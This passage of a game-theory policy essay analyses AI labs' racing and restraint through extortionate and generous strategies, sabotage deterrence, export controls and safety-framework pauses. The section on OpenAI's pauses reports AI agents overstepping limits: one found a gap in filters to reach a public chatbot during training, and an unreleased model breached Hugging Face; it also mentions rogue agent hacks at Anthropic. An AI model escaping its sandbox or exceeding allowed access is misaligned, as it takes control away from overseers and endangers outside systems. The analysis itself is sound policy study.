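If Lab B refuses, it gives up 1.25 a round while the standoff lasts, and gains 0.75 a round afterwards if Lab A gives way. If the chance of another round is 95%, refusing leaves Lab B better off as long as Lab A gives way within about nine rounds, or a little over two years of quarterly decisions. At 90%, Lab A has to give way within about four rounds. If Lab A will never give way, Lab B loses by refusing.

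Press and Dyson therefore advise the extortioner to fix her strategy and "go to lunch" if her rival merely adapts. If he understands her strategy, she should stay, watch for signs of refusal and consider lowering the factor, perhaps to 1. But if he refuses after she has gone to lunch, they write, "his resistance is futile". A self-interested Lab B would then accept, though people in experiments do not always do so.

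### Sabotage as a deterrent

A policy would be extortionate in the technical sense if its user responded each round to the rival's last move and kept the larger share even when the rival had shown restraint throughout. The four kinds of pressure considered here most resemble this.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe a standoff between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if a state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals will disable the project. The rivals might start with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally bomb data centres. They think the leading AI powers are already in this standoff.

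They share the view that restraint needs force behind it. They argue that voluntary pauses fail because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and because neither side can check on the other. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write.

MAIM is conditional, since it targets projects that threaten other states and leaves ordinary AI services alone. Otherwise it is extortion only in the everyday sense of a threat. Rivals are supposed to act when a project crosses a line, and the threat has worked if they never have to. Sabotage is also a third move that the prisoner's dilemma does not include. An extortioner in that game can only race in reply, so her rival can always get at least the payoff for mutual racing. A state that destroys a data centre can push its rival well below that.

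The terms favour neither side as long as both can sabotage equally well. But Hendrycks and colleagues add that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. A state with much better means of attack could demand inspections of its rival while refusing any itself, which would come closer to a biased rule.

*Against racing to AGI* gives some support to deterrence but argues that it would slow AI development rather than stop it for good. It also warns that deterrence could lead to military escalation. If AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. An extortioner who responds to racing by racing runs a smaller risk of war but still adds to the danger from AI itself.

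### Chip export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that as AI agents take over more work, the number of chips a country has may limit its economic strength. A government can tighten or loosen the restrictions every few months while keeping an advantage for its own companies.

However, the rules depend on a chip's performance, its buyer and its use, so a Chinese lab gets no more chips by holding back for safety than by racing. The controls may slow the lab down, but they do not make restraint the better choice.

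Washington could make its chip export controls conditional. It could release a quota of chips each quarter if Chinese labs had held back in the quarter before, and reserve a larger quota for its own labs. That would be much closer to an extortionate rule, but it would work only while the seller had something to withhold. Khawam (2026) makes a related point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers lose control of models once they publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, so export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

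Using trade for leverage also takes deliberate effort, which governments don't always make. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urge the US government to treat its programme for selling American AI abroad as economic statecraft. They worry that the programme will otherwise only approve deals that companies would make anyway.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

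On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before it gave any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

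According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It obeyed but objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers.

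On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

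This is the clearest case in which coercion held back an AI developer, and it took only hours. But the department was acting as a regulator. It does not choose between restraint and racing, its score does not depend on Anthropic's, and Anthropic could not lawfully refuse. The case also involved only one order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and had not needed to.

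Pressure of this kind could become more regular. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer limited its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The order to Anthropic may have made such requests harder to refuse. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

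The administration did not publish the framework, and Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* in October that outsiders did not know which models it covers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not disclosed the June order either. A developer that does not know the terms has to infer them from how officials treat each release. This puts it in a position a little like that of Press and Dyson's adapting rival, except that the regulator does not take a larger share for itself.

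### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the gravest risks, which the company defines as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Since April 2025 it has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions for any adjustment. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

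The clause may not last in this form. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. By August, one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also described early signs that another OpenAI model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

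Of the four kinds of pressure, this comes closest to a strategy in a repeated game, because OpenAI could use the clause after each release by a competitor and base its response on what the competitor had done. An extortioner sometimes races even after her rival has restrained, but the clause applies only after a rival's lapse and keeps OpenAI's safeguards stronger than the rival's. That makes it more like a generous strategy than an extortionate one, though OpenAI says only that it "may" respond, so a competitor cannot count on any particular reply.

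### Who can commit

The case for extortion depends on Lab A keeping to its rule even when it could earn more by breaking it. If Lab B refuses the terms, then in each round of mutual racing Lab B earns 1.25 less and Lab A 2.5 less than if Lab B had accepted. Lab A therefore has more reason to give way, and Lab B will accept only if it believes that Lab A can't or won't. Once Lab B restrains in every round, Lab A also has to resist racing all the time, which would earn it 5 a round instead of 3.5 until Lab B noticed and started racing again.

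The organisations involved find it hard to commit. The Commerce Department withdrew its order to Anthropic after eighteen days. OpenAI began to rewrite its framework about sixteen months after the last revision. Investors would see the cost of a standoff every quarter, and an election could undo a government's commitment. Publishing the rule would help, as would a contract with heavy penalties for breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want MAIM's escalation steps and each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge.

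An AI system might commit more firmly than people can. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory* chapter gives goal preservation and a long lifespan as reasons AI agents could use extortion. A company that let such an agent set its pace of development would have a more believable threat, but it would have to give up control over a safety decision.

The argument also holds only if Lab B cannot commit to a strategy of its own. That is plausible if Lab B simply adapts to its quarterly results, or if it depends on Lab A's government for chips or licences. It is much less plausible for two labs or states of similar strength. Lab B could be the first to make a binding announcement that it will restrain only on equal terms, and Lab A's best reply would then be to offer those terms. If both labs bind themselves at the same time, Lab A to an extortion factor of 2 and Lab B to equal terms, both race and earn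 1.

In the online discussion of Press and Dyson's paper, Press described a better outcome for two players who both understand these strategies, in which they agree to hold each other's score at 3. He called this an "enforceable treaty". If one player finds that her score has dropped, she may lower the other's by the same amount for the same length of time. Moves and penalties can be slow, which leaves time to negotiate. Under this treaty, however, Lab A would have to give up the larger share that made extortion attractive to it.

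## The case that extortion collapses and generosity lasts

Press and Dyson's argument involves one extortioner and one rival who never uses extortion. If extortion works as well as they say, other labs have good reason to adopt it. Suppose Lab B compares two years of results, finds that Lab A did better throughout, and copies Lab A's rule. Two extortioners soon race permanently, so both labs earn only the mutual-racing payoff and Lab A loses its advantage.

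Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when many players meet in pairs and the less successful copy the more successful. In biology, successful strategies spread through offspring, but companies copy each other too. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risk. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

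### Five strategies in one population

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, worked out what each of five strategies earns against the others in the donation game. With b = 3, c = 1 and an extortion factor of 2, the player named on the left earns these averages per round:

| | v. tit-for-tat | v. win-stay, lose-shift | v. extortion | v. always restrain | v. always race |
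|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| **Extortion** | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 2.29 | 0 |
| **Always restrain** | 2 | 0.5 | 1.14 | 2 | −1 |
| **Always race** | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

When a result depends on the opening moves, the figure is the average over the four ways a pair can open. For instance, two tit-for-tat players earn 2 each if both open with restraint and 0 if both open by racing. If they open differently, each alternates between restraint and racing and earns 1.

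An extortioner never earns less than the player she is facing. In a population, though, her success depends on her average payoff against everyone she meets, including other extortioners, from whom she earns nothing.

In a population where everyone always restrains, each player earns 2. An extortioner who joins earns 2.29 from each of them, so others copy her. As extortioners multiply, they meet each other more often, and their advantage disappears when there is one extortioner for every four players who always restrain, with both kinds earning 1.83. Hilbe and colleagues give the general ratio of extortioners to players who always restrain as c(χ − 1) to b + c, so a larger χ makes extortioners more common and lowers everyone's payoff. At χ = 5 the two kinds are equally common and each earns 1.25.

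This mixture does not survive once players can choose the other strategies. A player who always races would earn 2.4 in it, and one who plays win-stay, lose-shift would earn 2.08. (Hilbe and colleagues say that tit-for-tat could invade too, but on their own figures it would earn only 1.6.)

In a population of extortioners and tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat does at least as well as extortion in every match. Both earn 0 against an extortioner, but against a tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat earns 1 and extortion earns 0. In a population of extortioners and win-stay, lose-shift players, win-stay, lose-shift does better than extortion in every match. It earns 0.42 against an extortioner, where extortion earns 0, and 2 against a win-stay, lose-shift player, where extortion earns 0.84.

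Hilbe and colleagues looked for every Nash equilibrium among the five strategies, meaning every mixture in which no player could earn more by switching. Extortion appears in none of them. If b is more than 2c, a population that plays only win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium. If b is less than 2c, every equilibrium includes some players who always race. For other payoffs, the condition for the win-stay, lose-shift equilibrium is 2R > T + P, which the usual values just miss because 2 × 3 equals 5 + 1. The cooperative outcome is therefore less secure than this table suggests.

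### Winning every match and dying out

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, tested an equalizer, a rule that fixes the opponent's score. With the usual payoffs, their rule (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) holds any opponent to 2 a round. An equalizer outscores a win-stay, lose-shift player 2.45 to 2, but two equalizers earn only 2 each, while two win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 each. Equalizers died out from every starting share tested, from 10% to 90% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individual players, averaged over 40 runs, gave the same result.

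Extortion is weaker still, because two extortioners earn 1 each when they play each other. A newcomer who always restrains earns more than 1 against an extortioner, whatever the finite extortion factor.

Imperfect copying also works against these rules. Adami and Hintze filled a population with their equalizer and let its four probabilities occasionally change at random as players reproduced. The population drifted to a forgiving rule whose users show restraint 42% of the time after both sides have raced. Without those random changes, the equalizer would have narrowly held off this rule, by 2.125 to 2.11. The result seems relevant to AI labs because a lab that tries to copy a competitor's strategy from the outside will probably get parts of it wrong.

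Adami and Hintze found one exception. Equalizers that recognise each other can restrain among themselves and use the controlling rule only on outsiders. They then take over a population of constant racers once they exceed 20% of it. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be short-lived, because outsiders will learn to fake whatever sign the group uses. AI labs know who their competitors are and could hardly be fooled in that way. But a lab has only one pace of development, so it can't hold back towards one competitor while racing against another, as a player in these models can. Governments have more selective tools, such as chip sales.

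### Extortion as a way out of constant racing

Although extortion never lasts in these populations, Hilbe and colleagues found that it can help to establish cooperation. Suppose the only strategies are always race and win-stay, lose-shift. Racers earn 0 among themselves, and a lone player of win-stay, lose-shift earns −0.5 against them, because she restrains every second round and gets nothing in return. Win-stay, lose-shift does better than racing only if more than half the population plays it, so a population that starts out racing can keep racing for a very long time.

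An extortioner among racers earns 0, just as they do, so she is at no disadvantage, and extortioners can become more common by chance. Unlike racers, they reward restraint. With the figures in the table, a newcomer who always restrains does better than the rest of the population once extortioners make up more than 47% of it, and a newcomer who plays win-stay, lose-shift does better once they make up more than 54%. Win-stay, lose-shift then spreads and displaces the extortioners.

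Hilbe and colleagues simulated this with random pairs of players. In each step, one player compared her average payoff with another player's, and the more he earned relative to her, the more likely she was to copy his strategy. If he earned 1 more, she copied him 73% of the time. Occasionally a player picked a strategy at random. When the only strategies were racing and win-stay, lose-shift, racers dominated at every population size. When extortion was added, win-stay, lose-shift dominated in sufficiently large populations, and extortioners were never the most common type.

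Tit-for-tat did the same job slightly better. Its players earn 1 from each other and lose nothing to racers in the long run, so they spread because they do well, while extortioners need luck to spread. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studied players on a network instead of in a fully mixed population, and described extortion there as a "Trojan horse".

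Extortion therefore gives labs only a modest hope of forcing restraint. If everyone is racing, a lab loses nothing by switching to an extortionate rule, and the switch gives its rivals a reason to hold back. But they may never find out, because the extortioner always races after a round of mutual racing, so another lab has to hold back first. A lab that played tit-for-tat and opened with restraint would show at once that it was willing to hold back, though it would do badly in that round.

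### Why generous rules take over

Stewart and Plotkin studied all zero-determinant strategies in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Players who share a baseline earn it when they play each other, so a population of identical players does best with a generous strategy, whose baseline is R. Stewart and Plotkin proved that in any population of more than two, some generous strategy can displace any zero-determinant strategy with a baseline below R. They then simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players that all started with extortionate strategies, and the average baseline rose towards R.

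Consider a generous player in the donation game with a factor of 1.5. She always restrains after her rival has restrained, and after he has raced she restrains with probability 2/11. The extortioner from the table beats her by 1 to 0.5. But she earns 2 from another generous player, while the extortioner earns 0 from another extortioner:

| | v. generous | v. extortion | v. always race |
|---|---|---|---|
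| **Generous (factor 1.5)** | 2 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| **Extortion (factor 2)** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always race** | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

A generous player earns more than an extortioner does, both against generous players (2 versus 1) and against extortioners (0.5 versus 0). She therefore does better in any mixture of the two, although the extortioner outscores her whenever they meet. Constant racers are harder to displace, because she earns less than they do when nearly everyone races. Generous players need to make up only a ninth of the population to overcome this, whereas win-stay, lose-shift players needed to make up half.

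Even a clever newcomer can't exploit a generous population, because racing against a generous player can lower his payoff but never raise it above R. The newcomer who comes closest to succeeding races against generous players and shows restraint toward his own kind. He gains something each time a generous player forgives him, and he still earns 2 when he meets his own kind.

Keeping out a constant racer limits how forgiving the population can be. Stewart and Plotkin show that, when payoffs affect copying only slightly, the factor may not exceed (2N − 1)/(N + 1) in a population of N. This limit is just under 2 when N is large, and lower when N is small. For the simple kind of rule used here, a factor of 2 means forgiving two lapses in seven. A player who only had to deter a single rival could forgive two in three before constant racing gave the rival the same payoff as restraint. So the successful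 generous players retaliate after most lapses.

These rules also do well when players can adopt any memory-one strategy. In simulations that ran until new strategies had taken over ten million times, populations of more than a few players spent over 100 times longer near the robust generous rules than expected by chance. Hilbe and colleagues found win-stay, lose-shift dominant in large populations, but Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that displaces it. The two groups disagree about which cooperative strategy wins, though they agree that extortion wins only in very small populations.

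That exception matters here because only a few companies build the most capable models. *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games* (2014), also by Stewart and Plotkin, gives another reason for caution. It lets the payoffs change along with the strategies, and finds that when larger benefits from cooperation come with larger costs, cooperation can break down even as the payoff for mutual cooperation rises. A lab's restraint probably follows this pattern, because as models become more powerful, everyone gains more if a lab holds back, but the lab also gives up more.

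### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A lab with a generous strategy would hold back only occasionally while its rival raced. Anthropic's original policy required more restraint. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment, whatever its competitors did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In the game, a lab that did this would be playing always restrain from that point on, against which a constant racer scores 3 a round and an extortioner 2.29.

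On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy acknowledges that this had not yet happened, so Anthropic was acting on a prediction about its rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

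Another reason Anthropic gave was that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that the US government had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone.

Dropping the pledge was plainly not a generous move. The commitments that replaced it, however, look more like a strategy in a repeated game than the pledge did:

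- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own models until it does.
- If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay as needed until it can make such a case itself, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, it will make a serious effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

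July's revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

The promise to match careful competitors is conditional cooperation, close to tit-for-tat, and it claims no larger share for Anthropic. But the condition covers every relevant competitor, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the promise. Some protections against misuse for biological and chemical weapons stay in place whatever others do, which is the closest the policy comes to forgiveness. These protections may not be enough to start mutual restraint. If two labs each wait for strong evidence that the other is holding back, both keep racing, like two tit-for-tat players who open with a race. The generous rule above ends such a standoff through restraint in two rounds out of eleven.

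Rivals did copy Anthropic's 2023 policy, and Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes, along with its influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union. But they copied a framework for assessing risks, which is a much smaller sacrifice than a pause. Nobody learned how they would have responded to a pause, because Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause before it had to act on it. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a serious pause might have drawn in Elon Musk, who has often called superintelligence very dangerous, but this is a guess about one person.

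Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy may also make its later promises harder to believe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust, because the company abandoned its commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks making such specific commitments was the mistake. A generous strategy needs some commitment, because a rival has little reason to hold back unless it expects restraint in return.

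### OpenAI's pauses

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent found a gap in the filters and reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report that it ended the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

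OpenAI paused training for the second time in two months. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the security improvements OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face breach had proved insufficient. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and described "great cost and delays" to its research.

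Neither pause was generous in the technical sense. OpenAI set two conditions for resuming in September: confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it. Neither condition depended on what Anthropic or Google was doing. OpenAI stopped because continuing had become more dangerous for itself, which temporarily lowered its payoff from racing. Still, its competitors saw a leading lab give up valuable time, and their reactions are some evidence of how labs respond to restraint.

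The August pause drew no matching step at first. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its own guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might call for such a pause, and that neither company was stopping. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a pause in outside tests of those models' hacking abilities.

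Anthropic paused in response to two incidents of its own, which it had reported in late July, though the pause looks like reciprocity. OpenAI's announcement may have affected when Anthropic spoke publicly, but probably not why it paused. No rival appears to have stopped training in return for the September pause.

Nolan observed that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more careful than each other, without slowing so much that they lost customers. Such rivalry can produce some restraint even when neither company is using a strategy, because a reputation for safety is valuable in itself, but it gives a competitor little to rely on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

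By December OpenAI was asking for shared rules. It said its pause had hurt its competitive position and that a lab holding back alone could fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Under its proposal, developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before taking their models past agreed limits. OpenAI left open where the first limit would be and how a lab would pass the check.

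## The case that the AI race is a different game

Extortion theory assumes that a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back, since otherwise the lab would need no pressure to hold back. Supporters of the third position deny that this is true of advanced AI. They argue that the winning lab may lose control of its AI, and that the resulting disaster would harm both labs. If that danger is large enough, a lab would want to hold back as long as it was sure its rival would too.

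### Winning, losing and losing control

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on LessWrong in 2026, presents a small model. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. The winner takes W from the loser, so one side gets W and the other gets −W. With probability q, the winner loses control of its AI and both sides get −D. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone is certain to win, and if both build, each has an even chance.

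- T = (1 − q)W − qD, for racing against a restrained rival
- R = 0, for mutual restraint
- P = −qD, for mutual racing, since the chances of winning and losing cancel out
- S = −(1 − q)W − qD, for restraint against a racing rival

When q is between 0 and 1, R > P > S. The type of game therefore depends on whether T > R, which is true when q < W/(W + D).

With W = 10 and D = 20, the threshold is one third. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that and a stag hunt above it. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and a rabbit otherwise. Above the threshold, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both sides prefer mutual restraint.

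The threshold falls as the harm from losing control, D, grows relative to the benefit of winning, W. It is 50% if D equals W, 10% if D is nine times W and 1% if D is 99 times W. The essay quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is that high only for someone who thinks losing control is no worse than winning is good.

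Others had made the argument before. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, pointed out that one side can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), argues that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons for states to cooperate. If superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care most about survival, a race risks both war between great powers and loss of control.

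### How the assumptions move the boundaries

The essay's footnotes and the discussion below it loosen two assumptions. Suppose losing costs 5 instead of 10, perhaps because the loser shares many of the winner's values. At low q, both sides then prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, a game known as deadlock. Or suppose that a misaligned AI can cause the disaster even if it belongs to the side that comes second. If the two AIs fail independently, restraint becomes the better choice at high q even against a rival that races. Game theorists call that a harmony game. With W = 10 and D = 20, the boundaries are:

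| | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | never | q below 33% | q above 33% | only at q = 100% |
| **Losing costs 5** | q below 11% | 11% to 33% | q above 33% | only at q = 100% |
| **Either AI can cause disaster** | never | q below 33% | 33% to 50% | q above 50% |

Extortion can help only if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In deadlock, Lab B would gain nothing from a move to mutual restraint, so Lab A has no gains to share with it. In a stag hunt or a harmony game, Lab A has no reason to want more than equal terms.

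### An extortioner in the model

The essay describes a single race. Using its payoffs in a repeated game requires assuming that they apply afresh in each round, such as each new generation of models. This assumption works better if both labs can recover from a loss of control than if it ends the game. If each round of racing had a 20% chance of ending the game, constant racing would last only five rounds on average.

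At q = 0.2, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 4, 0, −4 and −12. The harshest rule available to an extortioner with a factor of 3 is (3/4, 0, 1, 0). If Lab B always restrains, Lab A restrains in 80% of rounds and averages 0.8, while Lab B averages −2.4. Those scores are 4.8 and 1.6 above the mutual-racing payoff of −4, a ratio of three, which matches the extortion factor. Lab B does better than if it raced throughout, but worse than if nobody built anything.

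The table shows the same factor at other levels of danger, always against a fully restrained Lab B:

| q | T | R | P | S | Rounds in which A restrains | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0 | −2 | −11 | 90% | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −12 | 80% | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | −6 | −13 | 70% | 0.3 | −3.9 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0 | −8 | −14 | 60% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

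At q = 0.4, T is below R, and Lab A averages −0.8 by extorting, while it would have averaged 0 with tit-for-tat. No other extortion factor above 1 would bring its average above 0 either, because Lab A now loses 2 in every round in which it races alone.

As the column on Lab A's restraint shows, an extortioner who keeps her factor at 3 races more often as racing becomes more dangerous, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use extortion for safety. Mutual racing gets worse as q rises, so her rival gains more from avoiding it, and she has to race more to keep her own gain three times as large. To avoid this, she would have to lower her factor as the danger grew.

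### How sure each lab must be

Above the threshold, each lab should restrain only if it trusts the other to do the same. At q = 0.4, Lab A gains 2 by restraining if Lab B also restrains but loses 6 if Lab B races, so it should restrain only if it is at least 75% sure that Lab B will. The required confidence is 93% at q = 0.35, just past the threshold, and 50% at q = 0.5.

The essay correctly notes that the cost of losing the race never turns a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but that cost does affect how much trust the labs need. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the trust needed at q = 0.4 would rise from 75% to 86%. So a government that dreads losing can see that mutual restraint is best and still race, unless it can check what its rival is doing.

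### When extortion can backfire

The claim that an extortioner never scores below her rival also depends on the payoffs. *Outlearning extortioners* (Chen and Fu, 2023) shows that it holds only if T + S is at least 2P. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 meet this condition easily.

In any round, the two labs' combined payoff is 2R, 2P or T + S. If T + S is at least 2P, the combined payoff is never below 2P, so the labs cannot both average less than P. An extortionate rule keeps both scores on the same side of P, so both are at P or above and the extortioner is ahead. If T + S is less than 2P, both scores can fall below P, and the extortioner then falls further below it than her rival.

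Chen and Fu illustrate this case with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3. With a factor of 2, the harshest extortionate rule is (7/8, 1/8, 1, 0). If the rival plays win-stay, lose-shift, the two players end up in a cycle in which they never both restrain in the same round. The extortioner averages −0.45 and the rival averages −0.23. If both had always raced, each would have earned 0.

In the model with W, D and q, T + S equals 2P, because when only one side races, the winner's gain cancels the loser's loss and the danger is the same as when both race. The extortioner therefore cannot be beaten, but it could be if T + S were any lower.

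At this boundary, the extortioner also loses the gain that rewards Press and Dyson's adapting rival for a first round of restraint. At q = 0.2 and a factor of 3, Lab B loses 8 by holding back for one round and gains 8 in the next, when Lab A restrains and Lab B races, so its net gain is zero. Two rounds of restraint in a row would leave Lab B 2 better off, but a lab that experiments one quarter at a time would not find that out.

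The gain returns if two racing labs are more dangerous than one, which may be true if rivalry makes both cut corners. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% when one lab races and 30% when both do. P then falls to −6, T + S exceeds 2P, and Lab B gains 1.78 from its first round of restraint. But two racers might instead end in a standoff, while a lone racer might dominate its rival and gain less than the rival loses. T + S could then be less than 2P, and extortion could backfire.

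### What restraint leaves undecided

The RAND study by Abraham and colleagues has the prisoner's dilemma in its title, but above a certain threshold its model becomes a different game. The first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates instead of keeping to the baseline pace, both lose c because of the added danger. Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to come first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

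The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a coordination game with the structure of a stag hunt if it is less. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold is c = 2. If c is 1, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 7, 6, 5 and 3, a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, they are 5, 6, 3 and 1, a stag hunt in which neither country gains by accelerating alone. T + S also equals 2P in this model, for any values of A, B, x and c.

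The fear of losing affects the threshold in the RAND model but not in the essay's model. In the RAND model, a larger gap between A and B makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. If coming second were worth 6 instead of 2, the threshold would fall from c = 2 to c = 1. In the essay's model, the loser's payoff has no effect on the threshold. The models differ because restraint is defined differently in each. In the essay, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so neither side can lose the race. In the RAND model, AGI always arrives, and two restrained countries each still have a 50% chance of coming second, a risk that each can reduce by accelerating.

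A slower race and a halt are therefore different games, even if people call both restraint. The slower pace that four labs endorsed in September 2026 is closer to RAND's baseline than to the essay's pause, so the fear of coming second would still matter.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that somebody may still win after a pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and its cost C is measured against a safe win worth 1. They vary the winner's advantage, the gap in capability between the two states, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

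| | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Mutual racing is no longer stable if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| **Winner takes all, low uncertainty** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Winner takes all, higher uncertainty** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), low uncertainty** | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, the states are in a stag hunt. Uncertainty makes a pause easier because it makes cutting corners a less reliable way to win.

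If one state is well ahead, the two may prefer different strategies. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both move at the same pace, and C is 2. With winner-takes-all stakes and low uncertainty, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard prefers to race. Pausing while the laggard races cuts the leader's chance of winning to 62%, but the leader still does better than if it raced too. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. The leader is poorly placed to extort the laggard, because it could punish the laggard only by racing. That would also hurt the leader, so the laggard has little reason to believe the threat.

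### Which side of the threshold the labs are on

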